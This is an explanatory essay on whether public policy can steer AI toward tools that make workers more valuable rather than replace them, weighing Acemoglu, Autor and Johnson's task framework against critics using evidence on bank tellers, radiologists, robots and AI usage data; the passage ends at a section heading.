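# Can policymakers tell labor-complementing AI from labor-replacing AI?

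## What does it mean to steer AI toward helping workers?

Steering AI toward helping workers means using public policy to change which AI tools companies develop and adopt, so that more of them make workers more valuable and fewer do the work in their place. It differs from redistribution, which accepts the technology as it is and shares the gains through taxes and benefits. The fullest case for steering is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Acemoglu and Johnson are 2024 Nobel laureates in economics, and Autor studies how technology changes jobs.

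### Work as a set of tasks

Textbook models usually treat a new technology as making workers or machines more productive at everything they do. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), start instead with tasks, the units of work that a person or a machine can perform. Making a shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. Technology can speed up any of these tasks or change who or what does them.

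Automation reduces the demand for labor by moving tasks from workers to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But it also makes production cheaper, so the industry expands and needs more people for the tasks machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new kinds of work for people, as computerized design did in textiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it puts labor back into production.

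Adding up the effects requires the labor share, the part of the value produced that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Total wages equal the value produced multiplied by the labor share. In the simplest version of the model, each task takes a fixed share of spending, and the tasks lie along a line of length one from N − 1 to N. Machines do all the tasks up to a point I, people do the rest, and the labor share is N − I.

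Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers receive 60 percent of output. An invention that raises I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50 percent, and output must then grow by a fifth to bring total wages back to their earlier level. Whether it grows that much depends on how much money the invention saves. If other inventions create new tasks and raise N to 1.1, the workers' share returns to 60 percent.

In this model, automation always lowers an industry's labor share but can raise or lower wages, while new tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor. The result for new tasks is partly a matter of definition, because Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that some new tasks suit machines better than people but exclude them.

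Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement cut the demand for labor by about 0.48 percent a year while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut demand by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labor share. After removing what the prices of labor and capital could explain, they attributed the remainder to automation where it was negative and to new tasks where it was positive. They then compared the results with separate measures of automation and new tasks. This method classifies technologies by what happened to pay, years after the fact.

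Economists disagree about how far the overall labor share has fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report a drop from 58 to 52 percent of US national income between 1981 and 2016. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen put the fall at two points, from 62 to 60, once pay in company shares is included. Acemoglu answered that the evidence is very clear for firms and sectors but "more complicated" for whole economies. If Cowen's figure is right, the national problem is considerably smaller, but the local one is less affected. Acemoglu's work with Restrepo found that wages fell for the welders, painters and other manual workers whose tasks robots took over.

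### Who chooses the direction of technology?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson criticize the belief that new technology raises productivity, higher productivity raises wages, and everyone therefore gains in the end, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2023), an article adapted from the book, traces the mistake to a confusion between average and marginal productivity. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add, and that can stay flat or fall while average output per worker rises. A plant that once made 1,000 parts a day with 100 workers, and now makes the same 1,000 with 50 workers and some robots, has doubled its output per worker but has no reason to hire a fifty-first.

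Sometimes the gains do reach workers. Henry Ford's factories automated a great deal from the 1910s onward, but they also created new design, clerical and machine-operating tasks, and the industry hired more people. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that technology has no fixed direction and that people choose where it goes. In recent decades, the people with the most power over that choice have mostly been managers and technology companies, and they have tended to choose automation and surveillance.

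Acemoglu and Johnson's best evidence that a choice exists comes from comparing countries. Acemoglu told Cowen that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs around their robots and created many new tasks, while American firms did not. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans calls their book's comparison across countries "a compelling case against the inevitability of these things". The comparison shows that firms can choose how to organize work around a machine. Steering is also supposed to influence which machines get invented, and the comparison is weaker evidence that anyone can do that.

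The technologies that most worry Acemoglu and Johnson are often mediocre. So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity too little to create much new demand for labor. Their standard example is the self-checkout kiosk. The store employs fewer cashiers, customers do the scanning, and groceries hardly get cheaper, so no other work expands to employ the displaced cashiers. In the arithmetic above, workers' share falls and output grows by much less than a fifth.

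But whether a machine is "so-so" depends on where and when it is used. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the savings depend on the wage, so the same machine raises productivity more where labor is scarce and expensive. Machines can also improve over time. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown reports Acemoglu's guess that in 10 or 15 years a kiosk might read a whole cart without any scanning, which he said would be "really efficient".

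### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, defining pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". This definition excludes a lot, because expertise earns a good wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, largely because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days. A tool that makes a difficult job easy can therefore cut the pay of the people who do it.

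The framework has five categories, and four of the examples come from the electrician's trade.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
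| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes, unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

A cable stripper speeds up an electrician's work without taking away any tasks, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI that augments workers. Yet it can reduce electricians' earnings, because wiring more buildings pushes down the price of wiring. If they do 20 percent more work and the price falls by 30 percent, they take in 16 percent less. Improving the stripper, which augments capital, raises the same problem, so Acemoglu and colleagues see no fundamental difference between augmenting labor and augmenting capital.

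"Ambiguous" describes the effect on those electricians, but workers in general may do better. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded in 2019 that capital-augmenting technology always raises the demand for labor, and that labor-augmenting technology does so under plausible assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a note that capital-augmenting advances can hurt the workers they directly affect even when labor gains in aggregate. A government that backed only the unambiguous category would pass over many tools that probably help workers overall.

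The cable-installing robot hurts installers more directly. Cheaper wiring may bring in many more orders, but robots will fill them, and the installers' know-how will be worth little in their next job. Even when a machine takes over a task, the effect on workers depends on which task it is. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors because they saved time, but went on strike in 2023 over AI because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

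Only technology that creates new tasks clearly helps workers. For example, modern buildings need people to plan, install and maintain network cabling and sensor systems, which takes expertise that electricians didn't need before. A new job title alone doesn't make a job "new work". Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues class them as closer to "more work" because people could learn them quickly and the pay was low.

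*What makes new work different from more work?*, an MIT Stone Center summary of research by Autor and three co-authors, gives the distinction some support. From 2011 to 2023, 18 percent of US workers held jobs introduced since 1970. They earned more than similar people in older occupations, but the premium shrank as more people learned the skills. Recent new work has gone disproportionately to professionals and managers, while people without a college degree have more often found it in lower-paid health and personal services. So even "unambiguously pro-worker" technology may do little for the particular people automation displaced.

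The pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen, is an example of expertise-leveling, which lets people do an existing task that they couldn't do before. A medical technician can now take a reading that once required a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse. This is good for the medical technician but may not be good for the other workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that most real technologies fall into several categories at once. They illustrate this with three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The occupation requires a federal certificate, and in 2024 it employed 161,000 people in the United States at a median pay of $79,000.

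The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training. The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who upload diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software then recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job.

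Acemoglu and colleagues class the Automator as pure automation, though it would also open the job to people who would otherwise have taken lower-paid work. They place the Assistant much closer to pro-worker AI because it lets mechanics tackle faults they couldn't fix before, but it is also partly expertise-leveling, since it lets novices take on work once reserved for veterans. They call only Liftoff unequivocally pro-worker, because in their example almost nobody maintains spacecraft yet, so the newcomers undercut no one. They admit that such a tool might be "relatively rare". Because they stipulate what each tool does to the job, the example makes the categories clear but can't show that an outsider could assign a real product to one of them.

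### The call to change course

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the market produces too few pro-worker tools, and they list nine directions for policy, from tax reform to research grants. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had already called for a similar change of direction in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argued that machines built to imitate people make workers replaceable, and that replaceable workers lose the bargaining power they need to claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu restated the case in July 2026, in an *Atlantic* article, *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, and on Conversations with Tyler, where he said that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and that public policy should have "a supporting role".

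On the podcast he also described pro-worker AI more loosely, as AI that enables workers "to do new or more sophisticated things", and gave nurses as an example. Under the five categories, a nurse taking over a doctor's task counts as expertise-leveling, which the February paper rates as ambiguous.

Critics of steering argue that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more valuable. They add that firms use the same tool in ways its designers never planned, so it replaces some workers and helps others. They also argue that governments are bad at choosing the direction of technology and would do better to share out the gains.

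## Can anyone tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers?

Steering works only if somebody can recognize a labor-replacing technology early enough to discourage it, and the economics blogger Noah Smith thinks nobody can. In Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, he sees no sign that Acemoglu and Johnson's "menu of technologies" exists, from which entrepreneurs choose either machines that replace people or machines that give them new things to do. The people who commercialized the telegraph presumably wanted the same things as those who commercialized the power loom, and Smith found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different invention for workers' sake. He also doubts that inventors know whether their inventions will create more tasks than they automate.

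The missing cases are a problem for steering, but Smith's argument about the labor share comes closer to showing that prediction is impossible. Acemoglu and Johnson count a technology as automation if the labor share falls once firms adopt it, and they would subsidize technologies that raise the labor share. Smith replies that nobody can apply this test to a technology that doesn't exist yet, and he is plainly right. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates came years after firms had adopted the technologies, and Acemoglu and Johnson concede in the book that taxes on automation are impractical for now because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology.

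Smith also suspects them of sorting past technologies by what happened to wages. They count electricity as good for workers because it created new industries, but electric appliances also automated a lot of housework. They credit the telegraph with creating work, and Smith asks why the couriers it replaced mattered less than the operators it employed. If economists classify a technology as mainly automation because wages stagnated, they can't then cite the stagnant wages as evidence of what automation does.

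The economist Joshua Gans extends this doubt to existing tools. Acemoglu and colleagues give, as one example of pro-worker AI, an aid that helps teachers work with pupils at different levels. They expect it to give teachers more sophisticated work, and suggest that schools might want to hire more of them. Gans points out that the aid might also let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling, a category that Acemoglu and colleagues rate as ambiguous. He thinks they hedge because nobody can be sure. Another of their examples is Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, which reportedly halved the time that engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but acknowledge that they have no data on its effect on wages.

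Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that no amount of data about a tool would be enough to predict whether it will replace workers, because "AI's impact on labor is a property of the economy, not of AI". Fertilizer, for example, doesn't automate any farm task, but it lets farms grow more per worker. Since people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, farms end up needing fewer workers. Smith similarly points out that British textile machinery coincided with stagnant pay in the early Industrial Revolution, while Chinese garment workers used later versions of those machines during a period when their wages rose sharply.

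### Two tools that save the same money

Suppose a product takes one hour of work per unit, split equally between two tasks. Workers earn $1 an hour, and customers buy 100 units. Tool A, an example of augmentation, makes workers 25 percent more productive at both tasks, so a unit takes 0.8 hours and costs $0.80. Tool B, an example of automation, has a machine do one of the tasks for $0.30 per unit. Workers still spend half an hour on the other task, so a unit also costs $0.80.

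If producers pass on all the savings, both tools cut the price by a fifth. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant and the wage doesn't change, purchases grow by a factor of 1.25^e, so total hours of work are 80 × 1.25^e with Tool A and 50 × 1.25^e with Tool B.

| Price elasticity (e) | Hours with Tool A | Hours with Tool B |
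|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 56 |
| 1 | 100 | 63 |
| 2 | 125 | 78 |
| 4 | 195 | 122 |

A tool in either category can raise or lower employment, depending on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Employment grows with Tool A whenever e is above 1, and with Tool B only when e is above about 3.1. Tadepalli is right that nobody could work out the result by inspecting the tool.

But the category is still informative. Whatever the elasticity, Tool A leaves 1.6 times as much work for people as Tool B. The labor share is 100 percent with Tool A and 62.5 percent with Tool B. An analyst could calculate both shares from working hours and machine costs, without any information about customers. Smith's objection is therefore decisive for inventions that don't exist yet, but weaker for a prototype whose working hours and costs can be measured.

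The ranking holds because the two tools save the same amount. If Tool B's machine cost $0.05 instead of $0.30, a unit would cost $0.55, and employment would grow whenever e was above about 1.2. At an elasticity of 2, Tool B would then provide 165 hours of work, compared with Tool A's 125. But its labor share would still be lower, at 91 percent, so an official who chose by labor share would back the tool that employs fewer people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the so-so automation argument in reverse for AI in general. It argues that if a machine is going to take over a task, workers should hope that it is vastly better than they are, because its output then becomes very cheap and spending shifts to the work that machines can't do.

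The value of expertise, which is what Acemoglu and colleagues care about, can also move in the opposite direction from the number of jobs. Employment of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, as ride-hailing apps opened the trade to almost anyone with a car and a phone, but their earnings fell relative to the average.

In real markets, the elasticity changes too. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied the American textile, steel and car industries over up to two centuries. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Later, the same kind of progress cut jobs. The broadwoven textile industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade but mostly, Bessen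 argues, because of technology and changing demand. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* explains that most adults owned one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century but had full closets by the mid-twentieth.

Someone who measured the elasticity correctly in 1850 and used it to predict 1950 would therefore have been badly wrong. But the change followed a pattern. In Bessen's model, demand responds strongly to price while a product is too expensive for most of its possible uses, and weakly once most people have enough of it. A forecaster can often tell which stage a market is in today, even if the turning point is hard to date.

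### Bank tellers and the second machine

Economists long cited bank tellers as a reason not to fear automation. Cash machines (ATMs) took over the teller's most common tasks. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reported that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Needing fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, 43 percent more in urban areas. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services, and the number of teller jobs did not fall.

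The new branches roughly made up for the smaller staffs (13 tellers times 1.43 is 18.6), but ATMs were not the only reason banks opened them. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes Autor's observation that deregulation allowed more branches in the same period. If the old rules had stayed in force, ATMs might have eliminated many jobs.

Mobile banking then gave customers little reason to visit a branch. By Oks's count, the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. On its *Tellers* page, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a higher count, 339,200 jobs in 2025, and projects a 13 percent decline by 2035.

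Tadepalli takes this as proof that the categories mislead. The iPhone doesn't imitate a worker, and he thinks it would easily pass as pro-worker technology, yet it harmed tellers more than the ATM, which was built to replace them. His argument is only half convincing. Few people looking at a phone in 2007 would have worried about bank tellers. But an app that deposits a check takes over a teller's task just as an ATM does, with the customer doing some of the work, as at a self-checkout kiosk. Anyone classifying the app rather than the phone would have called it automation. But they would have said the same about the ATM, and for about three decades they would have been wrong to expect job losses.

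Prediction became easier once people were using mobile banking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that the number of tellers would fall by 8.3 percent, or 41,800 jobs, between 2016 and 2026, partly because of online and mobile banking. The forecasters were right about the cause and the direction, but by 2025 the number had fallen by about a third from the 2016 level of about 504,000 implied by those figures. This was about four times the predicted decline, though some of the error was due to the pandemic, when teller employment collapsed.

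### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read medical images better than they could. Smith cites the forecast as an expert error, and the evidence so far supports him. Dans (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* that demand for radiologists grew 26 percent over the decade and that nearly all of them use AI daily. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians.

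Knowing that a machine could do a task was not enough to predict what would happen to the job. Bessen wrote in 2015 that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. But radiologists do more than read images, and patients who get a cheaper diagnosis still need treatment.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Demand for scans might have grown anyway, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without the software. A forecast about total employment can be wrong even when the forecaster has judged the machine correctly. The decade's result also may not be final. Bessen's account of the tellers was accurate about the ATM, but teller jobs were already disappearing when he published it in 2015, and AI is improving much faster than cash machines did.

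### Why studies of robots disagree

Studies conflict even on industrial robots, which factories have used for decades and economists have plenty of data on. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American local labor markets with more exposure to robots lost jobs and wages. On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith lists six later studies that mostly found gains, and he concludes that economists are as likely as technologists to misjudge whether a technology will replace workers.

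He describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper as a study of companies, but it compared local labor markets. Four of the six studies on his list do look at individual employers. Canadian companies that adopted more robots hired more people, and Spanish manufacturers that adopted them raised employment and output. A Finnish subsidy program that helped firms buy advanced equipment led them to employ more people. Japanese nursing homes with robots also hired more staff, although their existing nurses worked fewer hours.

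Studies of firms and studies of whole markets can reach opposite conclusions about robots and both be right. Suppose a town has two factories with 100 workers each. One installs robots, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other, growing to 120 workers while its rival shrinks to 60. A study of firms will link robots to job growth even though the town has lost 20 jobs. If the researchers compare the factory with its rival, the robots will look better the more jobs the rival loses. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites evidence of this pattern from France and Spain, where the growth of firms with robots hurt their competitors.

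Results also vary across markets. In Germany, robots displaced workers in manufacturing, but business services grew enough to prevent a net loss of local jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recounts that in Japan, cheaper robots led the industries that bought them to produce more and employ more people. Mann and Püttmann, whose study is on Smith's list, compared American local labor markets, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, but measured automation by patents and found that it generally raised employment. So whether a study examines firms or markets explains only part of the disagreement.

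Recent reviews find that robots have very little effect on employment or wages on average. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal overall effect on employment, with worse results in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. It also found that the published research leaned toward negative effects on wages. A review of 52 wage studies, summarized by its researchers for New Zealand's public broadcaster (RNZ, 2025), put the average effect close to zero.

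These averages count against the view that robots are a general threat to jobs. They also don't support Smith's claim that "essentially everyone" finds gains, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's result for the United States looks less like an outlier than he suggests. An average near zero can also hide large losses in one place and large gains in another. *Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper on 20 European Union countries, found that the effect of robots on jobs depended on conditions such as how many robots an industry started with and how much it relied on information technology. An official who knows only that a company has bought robots therefore has little idea what will happen to employment, even after decades of experience with them.

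### Displacement across the whole economy

A town's labor market is only part of the economy. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, published in August 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a technology's effects should be judged across society as a whole. If robots install cable, electricians can do other work, and the country gets both. The paper adds that most displaced workers find jobs again. In a government survey of Americans who had lost a job they had held for at least three years, about 66 percent were working again, including 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most who were back in full-time work earned at least as much as before.

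The history of farming supports ITIF's position. Agriculture employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 percent now, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold, according to AI Frontiers. But the English farm laborers who lost their winter work to threshing machines could not wait for long-run gains. The same article describes how they smashed the machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830.

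ITIF's figures on displaced workers are also less reassuring than they appear. A third of the people surveyed were not working, and the earnings comparison leaves out anyone who had not found full-time work. The survey covers people who lost their jobs for many reasons besides technology. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that automation creates work in other industries, but they cite evidence from the postwar United States that this effect has been fairly small. They also write that automation is "not immoral or intrinsically undesirable", although ITIF implies that they treat all displacement as a disaster.

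ITIF's standard makes prediction harder. To judge Tool B by its effect on the whole economy, a forecaster would need to know how much more of the product customers will buy, what else they will do with the money they save, where the displaced workers will go and what they will earn there. ITIF may be right that displacement usually benefits a country in the end, but while that is a reason for general optimism about technology, it doesn't help anyone judge a particular tool.

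## Can the same AI replace some workers and help others?

Someone who understood a tool perfectly would still have to guess how employers will use it. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two apps for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion, built by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, guides cleaners through their work orders. For a stubborn grease stain, it might name the right product and show a video of how to use it. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology. They call the first potentially pro-worker and the second not, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology".

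But an employer's intentions can change after the software is installed. Empowerment Companion already uses computer vision to check that each job meets the contract, and an employer could use those checks to discipline cleaners instead of helping them. Acemoglu and colleagues say they can't predict whether employers will find discipline more profitable. An official would learn more from the employer's rules, such as who sees the results and whether they count toward dismissal, than from the software.

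Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call a search tool at the US Patent and Trademark Office pro-worker, but that verdict also depends on how people use it. Examiners could once spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents to find out whether an invention was new. With the AI tool, called More Like This, a search takes seconds instead of hours, and examiners could use the saved time for deeper comparisons that were not feasible before. If they only do the same work faster, the tool may save labor without making their expertise more valuable. The same search results could lead to either outcome, depending on whether the office gives examiners more time for each application or just more applications.

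### When an assistant becomes a substitute

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to collaborate with workers more often than it replaces them. They argue that a machine working alone has to be almost flawless, while one that advises an expert can make mistakes and still be useful. By this reasoning, whether a tool replaces workers or helps them depends on its error rate. If a program gets one contract in five wrong, a law firm needs a lawyer to check every contract. If it gets one in ten thousand wrong, the firm may stop checking, even though it bought the program as an assistant.

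AI agents are taking on longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and models were improving so fast that METR needed much longer ones. An agent with a time horizon of one day would still fail about half the tasks of that length, so an employer would need people to check its work. Checking the work is a different job from doing it, though, and probably takes fewer people.

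Whether an AI model helps someone write or does the writing for them can also depend on the product built around it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how people use the company's Claude models in its chat and Cowork apps with how they use them in Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming. The typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork when the underlying model was the same.

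Anthropic is an early example of a company that relies heavily on AI agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees wrote more code and closed more sales per person, while junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge. If these changes are connected, the same agents are making experienced staff more productive and leaving less work for beginners. But the number of junior hires may not have fallen even though their share did, and an AI company isn't a typical employer.

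### Measuring what people do with AI

Once people are using a tool, researchers can study how they use it instead of relying on anyone's intentions. The Anthropic Economic Index uses Claude to sort samples of anonymized conversations by job task and by how the user worked with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, or only asks for adjustments to the result. It counts as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

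In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) put augmentation at 56 percent and automation at 41 percent of conversations on its chat site in January 2025. By August 2025 automation led by 49 percent to 47, but in November augmentation led again, by 52 percent to 45. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* puts augmentation at 53 percent in February 2026. Businesses that build Claude into their own software have used it mainly for automation.

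The chat figures leave out a growing part of the work. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report, *Learning curves*, that coding was moving from collaborative chats to more automated workflows elsewhere. When a programmer stops discussing code with Claude and hands it to an agent, that work no longer appears in the chat figures. The automated share of business traffic fell sharply in February, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

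More fundamentally, the index classifies conversations, not jobs. A shopkeeper who has Claude translate a contract counts as automating, even if she could never have afforded a translator and can now sell abroad. If a manager spends 13 rounds writing an article with Claude, that counts as augmenting, even if he used to pay a copywriter. The index only covers the person using Claude, who may not be the person losing work.

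Claude's users seem to expect AI to help them more than their junior colleagues. In a survey of about 9,700 users, Anthropic found that those who delegated the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects, and 57 percent of all respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent.

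### Fewer first jobs

Payroll records can show how those junior colleagues have fared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in 2025) uses data from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, divides them into five groups, and follows employment by age in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

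Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers arose because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

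Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's index to group occupations by how people used Claude. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly delegated tasks to Claude (automation), but not where they mostly collaborated with it. In a regression that included both kinds of use, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Collaborative use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The pattern for automation also held with newer usage data, while a simple comparison of occupations by collaborative use gave mixed results.

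This is the best evidence so far that the distinction between automating and augmenting is useful, even when a program draws it by reading chat logs. But the main results rely on usage data from early 2025, when young workers in exposed occupations were already falling behind, so nobody could have used those results in 2022 to decide which tools to encourage.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. At firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations. The difference shrank to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and further adjustments for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects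 employment, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked Danish workers' answers about AI chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. This conflicts less with the American results than it seems to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an occupation's average can stay flat while beginners struggle to get in. Researchers disagree more directly about how jobs disappear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues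 find no rise in departures, but they cite a study by Hyman and colleagues with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

### When automating an expert helps everyone else

Even when AI clearly takes over one worker's task, it may open a job to somebody else. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who write that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", make this argument against Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) and a related one in *Do we want less automation?* (2023). London taxi drivers, for example, used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge free, which lowered taxi drivers' wages but let almost anyone with a car offer rides.

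In the model, a product requires one specialized task and one ordinary task. Suppose 100 specialists do both and earn $100 a day, while 200 other people can do only the ordinary task well and earn $60 a day elsewhere. AI then takes over the specialized task, so all 300 can do the job. If each person's work is worth $90 a day after subtracting the cost of the AI, and employers compete for workers until they pay that much, each specialist loses $10 a day and each of the others gains $30. Total pay rises from $22,000 to $27,000 a day. If the specialists were the only workers available, they would all lose $10 a day, which is the Turing Trap.

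The good result depends on customers buying much more of the product at the old price. Three times as many people now make it. If the extra output lowered the value of each person's work to $60, the newcomers would gain nothing and the specialists would lose $40. The price elasticity of demand, which determined whether employment grew with Tools A and B, matters here too.

Agrawal and colleagues want policymakers to look at outcomes instead of asking whether a technology automates. They note that augmenting people with rare skills can widen inequality, while automating those skills can reduce it. They also show that AI can lower specialists' pay even if no employer adopts it, because the option to adopt it gives employers more bargaining power. An index of AI use would not capture this effect.

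### Which task the machine takes

Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), explain why removing a task from a job can raise or lower pay. Suppose 100 applicants can do a job's easy task, but only ten of them can also do its hard one. If a machine takes over the easy task, the same ten are still the only ones qualified, and they can spend the whole day on work that few others can do. Their pay tends to rise, but the occupation employs fewer people. If the machine takes over the hard task instead, all 100 qualify, so employment tends to rise and pay to fall.

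Autor and Thompson found both patterns in about four decades of American data. In occupations where automation took over the less expert tasks, wages rose and employment fell, while the reverse happened where it took over the expert tasks. The second group includes American taxi drivers, whose numbers grew but whose pay fell behind as ride-hailing spread. A government may therefore have to choose whether automation brings an occupation more jobs or better pay.

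Policymakers can also apply the distinction to AI before wages change. Anthropic calculated what would be left of various jobs without the tasks that people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex trip planning and be left with ticket purchases and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, travel agents' pay should fall and property managers' pay should rise, even though the same AI is automating tasks in both jobs. This prediction assumes that Claude takes over those tasks entirely and that the remaining work stays the same.

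### Could AI rebuild middle-class work?

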